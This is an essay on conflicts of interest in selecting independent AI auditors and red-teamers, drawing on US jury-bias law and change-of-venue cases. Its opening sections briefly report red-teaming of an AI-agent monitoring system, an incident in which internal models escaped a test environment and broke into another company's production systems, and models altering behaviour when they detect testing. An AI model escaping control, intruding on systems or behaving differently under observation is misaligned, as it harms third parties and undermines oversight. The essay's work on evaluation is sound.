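# Conflicts of interest in choosing independent auditors and red-teamers for AI systems

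## Who evaluates AI systems, and what a conflict of interest is

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system, or its developer's safety practices, and reports a judgement to others. Developers do most of this work themselves. Legislators, customers and to some extent the developers now want outsiders to do more of it. Choosing those outsiders is difficult because nearly everyone who understands the systems well enough to judge them has a conflict of interest, meaning that they have something to gain or lose from the judgement.

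On 29 September 2026, the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document containing a voluntary promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes laws in Illinois and California. The Illinois law, from July 2026, requires large developers of "frontier" systems, meaning the most capable ones, to undergo a third-party audit every year from 2028, by auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of them. The California law, from September 2026, lets organisations earn an official designation as verifiers if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but it doesn't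 require developers to hire one. It is unclear how many people have both the competence and the independence that these laws call for.

### What an audit, a red-teaming exercise and an investigation produce

In the simplest evaluations, a tester gives a system a set of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. Some evaluations measure what a system can do, such as whether it could help someone hack a company. Others look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying, and a few examine the developer's own safety procedures. The results inform decisions. NPR explains that a developer that finds its model is very good at hacking may make it refuse such requests from the general public, and a developer that finds its model lying may disclose this or postpone the release.

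An audit is more formal. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. The auditor reaches a conclusion and ideally states how much confidence it deserves. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from one where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to one where the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now and put the best current practice at level one.

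The people who rely on an audit include investors, insurers, and the businesses and government agencies that buy AI systems they cannot test themselves. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should hold only for the version and use that the auditor examined, so an updated model needs a new review. Even within those limits, readers often cannot check an audit's findings because they rest on confidential material that readers will never see. They have to trust the auditor, so they have reason to ask what the auditor stands to gain.

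A red-teamer looks for failures by acting as an adversary or a careless user would. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes adversarial red-teaming as structured attempts to get round a model's safeguards and draw out harmful behaviour, using techniques that malicious actors might use. The red-teamer's findings go first to the developer, who has to fix the vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one staff member of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a non-profit) spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A developer can usually confirm a reported vulnerability, but a report that finds none is much harder to interpret, since the system could be sound or the tester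 might not have tried very hard.

An incident investigation produces an account of what went wrong and why. In July and August 2026, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The affected company, regulators and rival developers all have reasons to rely on such an account, but none of them can rerun the event to check it.

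Terminology in the field is not settled. Brundage and colleagues reserve "verification" for confirming a specific claim and "evaluation" for measuring or characterising a system or an organisation, while Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish "assurance" from audit. A broad sense of "evaluator" that includes auditors, red-teamers and incident investigators is convenient for questions about selection, because the same doubt about conflicts of interest applies to all of them.

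### The kinds of evaluator

In-house teams do the most evaluation and have the most access. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can request a "deep dive" into a model's capabilities, which may include red-teaming by experts or work by outside evaluators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of developers' published safety policies, gave OpenAI's policy 25% for having third parties replicate its evaluations, because outsiders come in only when the company thinks it necessary. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, judged internal evaluations more mature than independent ones at the time and noted that they benefit from access to the relevant material. But it warned that organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be. Brundage and colleagues call in-house evaluation a structural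 conflict of interest and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

METR is probably the best-known non-profit evaluator. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has written that the organisation had not, up to that point, accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. However, non-profit status does not remove every stake. NPR reported METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its partly free use of the companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

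For-profit firms are newer to evaluating frontier AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to have access similar to an employee's. A different part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to promote the use of Anthropic's tools in other businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

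Government institutes are the remaining kind of evaluator. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes independent evaluations as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities at a given time. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which works on shared methods, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

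Academic groups also do a lot of testing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists Stanford's HELM, a public set of benchmarks, as an example. Most outside work of this sort relies on publicly available products and information, so it reveals little about what happens inside a company.

### How much of the work outsiders do, and who funds it

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier systems to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. System cards are the reports that developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally. Other organisations ran the remaining evaluations, about 166 in total or a little over two per card.

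The same outside evaluators also recur across developers, and in some cases a developer funds an organisation that helps evaluate it. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports the evaluators, and their money is significantly more concentrated than it would be by chance. That comparison is fairly weak, since hardly any field hands out money at random, and funders interested in AI safety would naturally pick from the same short list of competent groups. The concentration still matters for choosing evaluators, because two organisations that look separate may answer to the same donor.

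The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and they may leave out smaller gifts. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, names its donors on its *Funders* page, which omits individual gifts below $70,000 but lists a single grant of about $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch discloses more than it has to. If an organisation published nothing, the map would have a gap, and readers could not tell whether that organisation had a conflict of interest.

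The 68% also depends on the choice of system cards as the starting point. Developers write these cards, so outside work they chose not to cite doesn't appear. Plenty of outside work exists, at least on some subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 developer reports and 248 third-party sources on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. The 68% is therefore best read as the internal share of the evidence developers present when they release a model, not of all the testing that anyone does.

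### Conflict of interest, bias, error and independence

A stake is anything an evaluator stands to gain or lose from the finding, most obviously money, but also a career, a reputation, continued access to models or the vindication of a long-held belief. An evaluator has a conflict of interest when one could reasonably expect a stake to distort their judgement, whether or not it does. Because this definition concerns the evaluator's circumstances rather than character, conflicts are comparatively easy to establish, since contracts and shareholdings are usually documented.

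Bias is a state of mind that keeps a person from judging impartially. It is much harder to detect than a conflict of interest, sometimes even for the person who has it. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on research about forensic scientists, point out that bias can influence what experts notice and which evidence they pursue without conscious intent. They also explain that experts can hold views and still be neutral, so long as those views do not settle the finding in advance. This matters for AI because almost every expert in the field has opinions. Bias can exist without a stake in the result, as when a tester dislikes a company but would gain nothing from its embarrassment.

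An error is a wrong finding, whatever its cause. Much of the error in AI evaluation probably doesn't come from conflicts of interest. Researchers told NPR that test results often fail to predict how a system will behave in real use, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may change their behaviour.

Suppose two red-teamers test whether a model will help a user write malicious software. One of them owns shares in the developer. She works carefully and reports all three ways she finds past the safeguards, though the report costs her money. The other has no connection with the company. He sets up his test badly, so that it cuts off the model's answers before the harmful part, and he reports in good faith that the model is safe. Only the first red-teamer had a conflict of interest, yet her report was the correct one, and neither showed any sign of bias. It would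 still be reasonable to worry about her appointment beforehand, because whoever makes it has to decide before there is any report to examine, and her shareholding is one of the few relevant facts available then.

Independence concerns who appoints the evaluator, sets the scope and timetable, and decides what the public gets to read. According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers currently hold most of these powers. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the model Astra before release and that it received four, NPR reported. SecureBio cut down its assessment to fit. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty days. OpenAI's control over the timetable limited what SecureBio could find, even though nothing here suggests that SecureBio wanted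 a particular answer.

Conversely, an evaluator can be completely independent and still have a serious conflict of interest. An example is an academic who has no contract with any developer but has spent ten years predicting that these systems will fail. Fixing one problem may therefore not fix the other. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, the minimum conditions that evaluators propose address independence through access to models, and conflicts of interest through rules on recusal (stepping aside from a case) and pay that depends on the result.

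### The people who can judge

There are too few qualified evaluators to simply exclude anyone with a conflict of interest and choose from the rest. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with the developers' own staff and contractors, and cite other researchers' warning about shared social circles and a possible "monoculture" of ideas about risk. This is partly because people gain the relevant knowledge by working on these systems, and the developers have most of the systems and much of the money. Barnes says that METR has to compete with them directly for staff.

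Even the literature on these conflicts of interest comes largely from people with a stake in the matter. The Forum represents the developers. Kalkar and her co-authors work for evaluation bodies, and the long author list of *Frontier AI Auditing* includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could expect more work if audits became routine. Their arguments shouldn't be dismissed for this reason, and many are inconvenient for someone powerful. But their affiliations suggest that it would be hard to find an informed person who is disinterested, and everyone in the field has more at stake after a system fails in public.

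Courts have faced a version of this difficulty for centuries in choosing juries. Before a trial, the judge or the lawyers question prospective jurors to find out whether they can be impartial, a procedure called voir dire. A lawyer who finds reason to doubt a juror's impartiality can make a challenge for cause, which asks the judge to remove that person for a stated legal reason such as bias. The judge must rule with only indirect evidence of what the person thinks, and usually cannot expect to learn later what the correct verdict was. Those who choose AI evaluators are in much the same position. Jury law is useful to them because it distinguishes bias proven in a particular person from bias presumed from that person's position, and because judges have had to apply it to crimes that affected a whole community. The comparison is imperfect because courts can look for jurors who know little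 about the case, while evaluators must know about AI to be useful.

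## Actual, implied and inferable bias in jurors

American courts took their rules on biased jurors from English common law, which gave a party two ways to object to a juror's partiality. Gross describes both in *If Skilling Can't Get a Change of Venue, Who Can?* (2013). In a principal challenge, the party proved a fact about the juror's position, such as kinship with the other side, and the court conclusively presumed bias, even if the juror could be shown to be fair. In a challenge to the favour, the party pointed to circumstances that made bias probable, and the court had to decide whether the juror was partial.

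William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, listed the grounds for a principal challenge, which included kinship with a party within the ninth degree, an interest in the case, a pending lawsuit against the party, and having taken money for a verdict. A juror could also be challenged for being the party's master, servant, adviser or attorney, or for belonging to the same society or corporation. A Connecticut court summarising the common law in 1925 added having formed or expressed an opinion on the question at issue. Apart from opinions, nearly all of these grounds are facts about relationships and money, which a court can establish without knowing what the juror thinks.

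Chief Justice John Marshall explained the reasoning in 1807, while presiding over Aaron Burr's trial for treason. *United States of America v. Ricardo Mitchell* (2012), a Third Circuit decision, quotes him at length. Marshall said that the law bars even a party's most distant relative from the jury. The relative may never have met the party and may declare that he feels no prejudice, but he is excluded because "in general persons in a similar situation would feel prejudice". On this reasoning, excluding the relative does not accuse him of anything. The court excludes all relatives because it has no good way to tell the fair ones from the unfair ones.

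### Three doctrines in current law

Federal courts now call the two common-law ideas implied bias and actual bias. Implied bias is a presumption that nobody can rebut, and it is unrelated to the "implicit bias" of psychology. The judges in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Torres* (1997) preferred the term "presumed bias", because "implied" might suggest a mere hint. They also recognised a third category, inferable bias, which lies between the other two. Each federal appeals court covers a region called a circuit, and its rulings do not bind the other circuits.

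| | Actual bias | Implied bias | Inferable bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the facts must establish | This juror has a state of mind that prevents impartial judgement | The juror holds a position in which the law presumes bias | The juror has disclosed a fact that carries a significant risk of partiality |
| Usual evidence | The juror's admission, or the judge's assessment of the answers | Proof of the position alone | Facts that emerge during questioning |
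| Weight of the juror's promise to be fair | Often decisive, though the judge may disbelieve it | None | Usually none, though in marginal cases the judge may ask and be persuaded |
| Removal | Mandatory once the judge finds bias | Mandatory | At the judge's discretion |

The party who objects to a juror normally has to prove the bias, although a judge can also remove a juror without being asked. Trial judges have broad discretion in deciding whether actual bias exists, because they have watched the juror answer, but once they find it, the juror cannot serve. In *United States v. Mitchell* (2009), which is unrelated to the Third Circuit case of the same name, the Ninth Circuit confirmed that one partial juror is enough to deny a defendant the constitutional right to an impartial jury.

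The jury selection in *Torres* shows how actual and inferable bias differ. The government accused a lawyer and a bank branch manager of laundering money from heroin sales. The manager had split large cash deposits into sums below $10,000 to avoid the reports that federal law requires above that amount, a practice called structuring. Prospective juror No. 27 had once done the same with a property partnership's money. He told the judge that he could not be impartial because her explanation of the law made him feel accused of a crime. She removed him for actual bias.

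Juror No. 7 was a harder case. She had worked in the payroll department of a cemetery business, which for two or three weeks had split its cash withdrawals to avoid filing the reports. She never said that this would make her unfair, and the judge removed her without asking whether it would. The Second Circuit held that the judge could not have found actual bias without that question. It also refused to treat everyone who had once behaved like the defendant as biased as a matter of law. But it upheld the removal, because the juror would have had to sit through weeks of evidence about structuring and, in judging the manager, consider whether her own conduct had been legal. The court added that it was not calling it an error to keep her. Inferable bias therefore allows a judge to remove a juror who poses a serious risk of bias without finding that she is actually biased.

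### Government employees

The government is a party to every federal prosecution, so a federal employee on the jury works for one of the sides. In *Crawford v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court treated government employment as disqualifying a juror. It reasoned, in a passage the Third Circuit quotes, that a person's relations with a party could bias him even if he was "quite positive that he had no bias".

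This rule was awkward in Washington, where the government employs a large part of the population. Congress passed an Act in 1935 that let most government employees and pensioners serve on juries there, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Wood* (1936). A jury that included a Civil War pensioner, a Treasury clerk and a Navy Yard clerk had convicted a man of stealing from a private company. He had no proof that any of the jurors was actually biased, but the local appeals court sided with him. A dissenting judge there, in *Wood v. United States*, noted that more than 100,000 employees were affected and ranked them high in intelligence, character and general fitness to serve. The Supreme Court held that an impartial jury did not require excluding all of them. Defendants could still challenge any of them for actual bias, and the trial judge was supposed to look carefully at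 the nature of each one's job.

In 1948, in *Frazier v. United States*, the Supreme Court extended this principle to a narcotics trial in which every juror worked for the government. *Dennis v. United States* (1950) was a harder test of it. Dennis, a Communist Party official, had refused to appear before the House Committee on Un-American Activities, and a jury made up largely of government employees convicted him of contempt. An executive order at the time allowed the government to dismiss employees it had reasonable grounds to believe were disloyal. Dennis argued that no employee would risk that suspicion by voting to acquit a communist. The Court replied that he had been free to prove actual bias and had failed to do so. Justice Reed, who agreed with the result, thought that judges could still bar government employees for implied bias where a case's circumstances made them unsuitable.

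The Court distinguished *Crawford* because the earlier statute had not made clear that Congress wanted government employees to serve on juries. It did not show that *Crawford* was wrong about unconscious bias, and a clerk who feared dismissal in 1950 had a more obvious reason to convict than the clerks in *Wood*. The main differences were that government employees had become a very large class and that most of them had nothing to do with the prosecution.

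In *United States v. Polichemi* (2000), where the connection was closer, the Seventh Circuit did presume bias. The juror had worked for 15 years as a secretary in the prosecuting office, though in its civil division. The court conceded that such a juror might be objective, but said that the law errs on the side of caution. It added that a juror with even a tiny financial interest in the case must be removed. The amount does not matter, presumably because a judge would otherwise have to guess how much money it takes to influence each juror.

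Courts sometimes presume bias because of what jurors have heard. In *Leonard v. United States* (1964), a man was tried twice in succession over forged endorsements on government cheques and a related charge. Five members of the second jury had been in the courtroom when the first jury announced its guilty verdict, as the Fifth Circuit recounted in *Solis v. Cockrell* (2003). The Supreme Court reversed the conviction after the government's lawyer accepted that people who had just heard such a verdict should be automatically disqualified.

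### A job application during the trial

The leading modern case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Phillips* (1982), concerns John Smith, a juror in a 1974 New York murder trial. During the trial he applied for a job as an investigator with the District Attorney's Office, which was prosecuting the case. The two prosecutors learned of the application more than a week before the trial ended but did not tell the judge or the defence, although three alternate jurors were available to replace him. The jury convicted the defendant, Phillips, and Smith telephoned the office the next day to ask about his application.

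After a post-verdict hearing, the trial judge called the application an indiscretion but found beyond a reasonable doubt that it had not influenced the outcome. Years later, a federal judge agreed that there was too little evidence of actual bias but presumed bias anyway, reasoning that the average man in Smith's position would expect the verdict to affect his chances of getting the job.

The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. The majority said the remedy for suspected partiality was a hearing at which the defendant could try to prove actual bias, and Phillips had already had one. It rejected the claim that a juror's own testimony was inherently suspect, quoting the view in *Dennis* that a person honestly trying to keep an oath is well qualified to say whether he is unbiased. It also warned that few trials would be constitutionally acceptable if every potentially compromising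 situation required a new trial.

Justice O'Connor joined the majority but wrote separately that the doctrine of implied bias could still apply in "extreme situations". Her examples were a juror who turned out to be an actual employee of the prosecuting agency, a close relative of someone involved in the trial or the crime, or a witness to the crime. In such cases, she wrote, the verdict should not stand even if a hearing found no bias. Lower courts have relied on her list ever since.

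Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought that a hearing could never settle a case like this one. Smith might have voted to convict deliberately in order to get the job, or he might have favoured the prosecutors without noticing, because he hoped to join them. He was unlikely to admit deliberate bias, since that would have exposed him to criminal punishment and damaged his career, and he could not report bias he hadn't noticed. The dissent is more convincing on whether a hearing could detect bias in Smith. The majority's stronger point is about how disruptive the remedy would be. The federal courts were reviewing a state conviction years after the trial, had to presume that the state judge's findings were correct, and could only order a retrial or Phillips's release. Replacing Smith with an alternate during the trial would have caused almost no disruption.

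### The argument for presuming bias

The argument for presuming bias assumes that people can be biased without knowing it, as the Court said in *Crawford*, and that those who do know may have reasons to hide it. O'Connor accepted both points in *Smith*. If they are right, jurors who are fair, who deceive themselves or who lie will all say they can be fair. A judge who watches closely may catch some of the liars, but will have more trouble spotting jurors who are sincere but mistaken.

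The next premise is that most people in certain positions would be prejudiced, so a court can learn more from the position than from the juror's answer. The judges don't offer much evidence for this empirical claim. The Second Circuit says certain relationships and experiences are strongly correlated with bias, but cites no data. The claim is very plausible for a prosecutor's brother and much less so for a distant cousin.

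The last premise is that seating a biased juror is worse than removing a fair one. A defendant with a biased juror loses the right to a fair trial, while a fair person who is sent home loses very little, and someone else can usually take the seat. Several courts therefore say that judges should remove a juror when they are in doubt about the juror's bias. Given these premises, it makes sense to exclude everyone in the suspect position without asking whether they can be fair.

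The presumption excludes some people who would have judged fairly, as the courts that use it admit. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how many fair people the rule removes and how easily others can replace them, so the last premise weakens as the pool of jurors shrinks. The Third Circuit considered this when it declined to widen the presumption in a case from the Virgin Islands, where a broad rule could make it hard to fill a jury. A judge also cannot make an exception for someone who is clearly fair but falls into a category that a court has created.

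Courts therefore prefer to question the juror when they think questioning could work. In *Solis*, for example, a juror in a Texas burglary case called Tellez told the others during deliberations that the defendant and some of his brothers broke into people's homes. Tellez lived within two blocks of the defendant and had known of the family for more than 20 years. At a hearing, the forewoman testified that he said this only after all twelve had voted to convict, and that the others told him to stop. Tellez testified that he had voted on the evidence. The Fifth Circuit accepted the outcome of the hearing because nothing suggested that Tellez had a reason to lie or an emotional involvement that the trial judge could not have seen. The court would expect a hearing to fail when the circumstances might affect jurors in ways they don't realise, or lead them to withhold the truth.

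That dividing line is sensible, but it fits badly with the result in *Smith*, where the juror had a reason to withhold the truth. It also depends on somebody asking the right questions. In the Ninth Circuit case, a drug trial, a prospective juror said that a dealer had killed her uncle in Mexico about ten years earlier. She first said she would be fine, but when the judge pressed her, she said she thought it would affect her. Nobody asked whether she meant her fairness as a juror, and neither lawyer objected to her. The appeals court found her answers too ambiguous to require the judge to remove her, and upheld a conviction that carried a mandatory life sentence. One of the three judges dissented because the juror had said it would affect her.

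### The average-person test

To decide whether to presume bias, judges first establish the relevant facts, such as how closely the juror is related to a party. They then ask whether an average person in the juror's position would be prejudiced, and in particular whether the connection would be likely to create a substantial emotional involvement in the case. They ignore what the juror says about his or her own fairness. The threshold is high, and several courts require it to be "highly unlikely" that the average person could remain impartial.

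The two jurors in the Third Circuit's *Mitchell* show how the test works. Police officers in the Virgin Islands had arrested Ricardo Mitchell with a pistol whose serial number was filed off. At his trial, Juror 28 said she was a close cousin of the prosecutor but could still be fair. Juror 97 issued uniforms and supplies for the police department and was a colleague of two officers on the witness list. She too said she could be impartial. Both served, and the jury convicted Mitchell, who received a 15-year sentence.

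The Third Circuit held that the law presumes bias in a close relative of a party, and that the prosecutor counted as a party for this purpose. The bond between close relatives is strong enough, on average, to make prejudice likely, while a distant relative probably wouldn't feel much involved. The judges also considered how the trial would look to the public if a prosecutor's close relative helped decide it. But "close cousin" could mean a first cousin, or a remote one who happened to be a friend. The judges sent the case back to find out which, and said that if the juror was a close relative, Mitchell must have a new trial regardless of her promise to be fair.

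The majority refused to presume that Juror 97 was biased. She worked for the agency that had investigated the crime, and O'Connor's example covered only employees of the prosecuting agency. No earlier court had presumed bias in colleagues of police witnesses, and the majority doubted that trial judges could consistently distinguish close colleagues from distant ones. It preferred to rely on questioning for actual bias and on peremptory challenges, which let each side remove a limited number of jurors without giving a reason. Mitchell had conceded that there was no evidence of actual bias in Juror 97.

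Judge Jordan dissented on this point, arguing that someone who works closely with the testifying officers may be at least as likely to be biased as an employee of the prosecutor's office. He wanted the trial court to find out how often the juror dealt with them. If the test is how the average person would feel, he seems right that the working relationship matters more than the name of the employer. The majority's answer is mostly that a rule about relatives is easier to apply predictably, because courts have centuries of cases on relatives and almost none on colleagues.

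### Where federal courts still disagree

After *Smith*, some appeals courts wondered whether the Supreme Court had abolished the doctrine of implied bias without saying so. Most have since concluded that it had not, and the Fifth Circuit has said that nothing in *Smith* rejects the doctrine. In its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025), the Department of Justice said that the defendant, a convicted robber called Davis, had identified no court that refuses to hear such claims. But the Eighth Circuit, which ruled against Davis, had considered such claims since *Smith* and never upheld one. The juror he objected to had been the victim of an armed robbery 47 years before the trial.

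Courts disagree more clearly about relatives. The Seventh Circuit has said that it presumes bias when a juror is related in any degree to a principal in the case, which is close to what Marshall said in 1807, while the Third Circuit limits the presumption to close relatives. Courts also differ over employees. In *United States v. Allsup* (1977), the Ninth Circuit presumed bias in two bank tellers because the defendant was accused of robbing another branch of their bank. The Second Circuit has expressly declined to follow that decision and has repeatedly resisted presumptions based on a juror's occupation.

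It is also unclear how much a juror's honesty should count. In its 2009 decision, the Ninth Circuit quoted an earlier statement that it had never presumed bias in a juror who answered honestly during selection. In Mitchell, Juror 28 volunteered her relationship with the prosecutor, but the Third Circuit was still prepared to order a new trial. The Ninth Circuit described only two theories of juror bias, actual and implied. Inferable bias comes from the Second Circuit, although some state courts, including Nevada's, have adopted it.

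Finally, appeals courts differ on whether to defer to the trial judge. Davis argued that most defer, while the Ninth and Tenth Circuits decide implied bias afresh. The Department of Justice replied that fresh review would not have changed the result in his case, and denied that the lower courts were meaningfully divided on how to evaluate these claims. It wanted the Supreme Court to decline the case, so it had a reason to play down any disagreement. Still, it is right that several of the apparently conflicting decisions rest on very different facts.

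### Three evaluators under the doctrines

Suppose someone has to choose one of three candidates to evaluate an AI developer's new model. One owns shares in the developer, one has applied for a job there, and one has criticised it in print. All three are competent and say they can be fair.

Under the jury rules, the shareholder would be disqualified. Owning shares gives her a financial interest in the result, which was a ground for a principal challenge at common law and remains a standard case of implied bias. The appointer would only need to prove that she owns the shares. She would be excluded even if the holding was small, or if she was scrupulous enough to report findings that cost her money. The rule would sometimes exclude the best evaluator available, but its defenders would accept that because the appointer would not have to guess whether an evaluator is actually biased.

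The job applicant is in much the same position as the juror in *Smith*, so the law would not presume that he is biased. If he already worked for the developer, he would fall under the common-law rule about a party's servants and would have to be removed. This distinction is odd, since an applicant may have more reason to please the company than an employee whose job is secure. But *Smith* only decided that a court need not throw out a verdict already reached. Someone choosing an evaluator has not yet received a report and may have other candidates, so inferable bias is a better standard. The pending application is disclosed and carries a serious risk of bias, so the appointer may turn him down without proving that it would affect his work. The appointer probably should do so if another competent person is available.

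The critic has no money at stake and no relationship with the developer. Opinions about a company would not normally disqualify her under current law, because courts don't require jurors to know nothing about a case or to have no impression of it. Tellez thought the defendant's family had a habit of burglary, and the conviction stood. The appointer would therefore have to look for actual bias by reading what she wrote and asking what evidence would change her mind.

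Much depends on what she criticised. If she objected to the company's lobbying and the evaluation tests whether its model can help someone build a weapon, the article is weak evidence of how she would judge the results. If she wrote that this very model was dangerous, she has expressed an opinion on the question at issue, which the Connecticut court in 1925 treated as grounds for automatic exclusion. A modern judge would more likely compare her with Juror No. 7 in *Torres*. A finding that the model is safe would mean her article was wrong, so she would be judging her own past conduct as well as the developer's. The appointer could reasonably reject her for that reason, or keep her if her answers were convincing. An evaluator who had publicly praised the model's safety would raise the same problem.

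## When a crime or loss touches every possible juror

The rules on juror bias assume that a judge who removes one juror can find another without the same problem. That may be impossible when a crime or financial loss has affected nearly everyone in the area the jurors come from, because the whole community then has a stake in the verdict. The usual remedy is to move the trial elsewhere, which is called a change of venue.

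The US Constitution promises the defendant an impartial jury and also requires the jury to come from the state and district where the crime took place. These requirements can conflict when a crime has affected everyone there. Gross explains that the founders saw no contradiction, because they expected jurors to know something about the defendant, the witnesses and the neighbourhood, and treated that knowledge as a qualification. Modern courts want jurors to rely only on the evidence they hear at trial, and they let a defendant who faces extreme local prejudice give up the local jury and ask to move the trial.

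### How a stake differs from publicity

Most of the case law on moving trials concerns publicity. Justice Ginsburg's opinion in *Skilling v. United States* (2010) describes the leading example, *Rideau v. Louisiana* (1963). A television station broadcast a film of Wilbert Rideau confessing to a bank robbery, kidnapping and murder. The film aired three times, to audiences as large as 53,000, in a parish of about 150,000 people. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction without examining the jurors' answers to questions about their fairness. In *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961), the Court examined the jurors' answers and found that eight of the twelve had thought the defendant guilty before the trial. It gave little weight to their promises to be impartial.

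Publicity gives jurors information or opinions that they may forget or manage to set aside, whereas a stake can give them a reason to want a particular verdict even if they have read nothing about the case. An electricity customer who ignores the news still has to pay the bill if the utility loses. The two often occur together, since events that harm a whole city also fill its newspapers, and judges don't always separate them. But waiting for the coverage to die down doesn't reduce a stake, and moving the trial helps only if people in the new place have less at stake.

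### The Oklahoma City bombing

On 19 April 1995, a truck bomb destroyed a federal office building in Oklahoma City. It killed 168 people, injured hundreds more and damaged the federal courthouse. The total cost was about $652 million, according to a state assessment. The government charged Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols and said it would seek the death penalty. In *United States v. McVeigh* (1996), Judge Richard Matsch moved the case to Denver.

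Nobody argued for a trial in Oklahoma City itself. An earlier judge had called the prospects of finding an impartial jury there "chancy" and picked Lawton, also in Oklahoma, but the courthouse in Lawton needed at least $1 million of work. The government then proposed Tulsa. Matsch concluded that the defendants could not get a fair trial anywhere in the state.

He reached this conclusion without questioning any prospective jurors, although he acknowledged that courts in his circuit prefer to question them first. He didn't want to wait because the trial would need special security and other preparations wherever it took place, and because he thought a failed attempt to choose a jury would create more publicity and make the next attempt harder. His evidence came from a four-day hearing, recordings of the news coverage, and opinion surveys that he considered crude.

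Matsch worried less about publicity itself than about how closely Oklahomans identified with the victims. Jurors in small towns had always heard gossip about their cases, he wrote, and careful jurors could disregard it. News reports elsewhere had become mostly factual within weeks, but Oklahoma stations were still broadcasting interviews with bereaved families in December. Politicians described the state as a family, and many residents wanted to serve on the jury to prove they could be fair. Matsch admired their pride but feared it could turn into a prejudice that "may go unrecognized in those who are affected by it". He trusted jurors less when they would "feel a personal stake in the outcome" or feel obliged to return a verdict their community could accept. He inferred that many Oklahomans would regard only a conviction and a death sentence as just.

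According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bomb Trial to Move Out of Oklahoma*, the move angered many survivors and relatives, many of whom were government workers who could not afford to travel to Denver. Oklahoma's governor suggested that the decision had been easy for Matsch, who lived in Denver. Matsch had recognised the hardship for victims in his order but thought a fair trial mattered more.

Moving the case didn't end the problem of publicity. News organisations later published stories that McVeigh had made incriminating statements, and his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, delay the trial for at least a year or move it again. Matsch refused in a second order in *United States v. McVeigh* (1997). Another move would probably have achieved little, because a report of a confession can reach Denver as easily as Oklahoma City. The first move had at least produced a pool of jurors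 who had not lived through the bombing and would not have to face its survivors at work.

### Enron's collapse in Houston

Enron, an energy company based in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after executives exaggerated its financial health. Thousands of employees lost their jobs and retirement savings. Houston's hotels, restaurants and accounting firms lost business, and community groups lost millions of dollars in donations. Enron had so many local ties that the entire federal prosecutor's office in Houston withdrew from the investigation. The government assembled a team from around the country and eventually charged Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive.

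Skilling asked twice for a trial outside Houston. The trial judge refused both times and relied on jury selection. He sent 400 prospective jurors a 77-question form, based largely on a draft by Skilling's lawyers, which asked about their opinions of Enron and their links to anyone its collapse had hurt. The judge excused about 90 people for hardship, and the two sides agreed to drop another 119 for bias, hardship or disability. About 160 people came to court, where the judge spent about five hours questioning them one at a time and letting the lawyers follow up. The jury convicted Skilling on 19 counts and acquitted him on nine.

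The Fifth Circuit held that the publicity and the "sheer number of victims" raised a presumption of prejudice, but that the seated jurors' answers had rebutted it. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Skilling had received a fair trial, but Ginsburg, writing for the Court, held that no presumption had arisen. Over 4.5 million people in the Houston area were eligible for jury service, and she found it hard to believe that the court could not find twelve impartial ones. The press had published nothing as damaging as Rideau's filmed confession, and more than four years had passed since the bankruptcy. The jury had also acquitted Skilling on nine counts, which suggested that it had weighed the evidence on each count.

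Ginsburg accepted that harm on this scale called for careful checks on jurors' connections to Enron, but thought the questionnaire and individual questioning had provided them. Eleven of the sixteen jurors and alternates reported no connection to Enron, and the rest had only slight ones, such as having once met someone who worked there.

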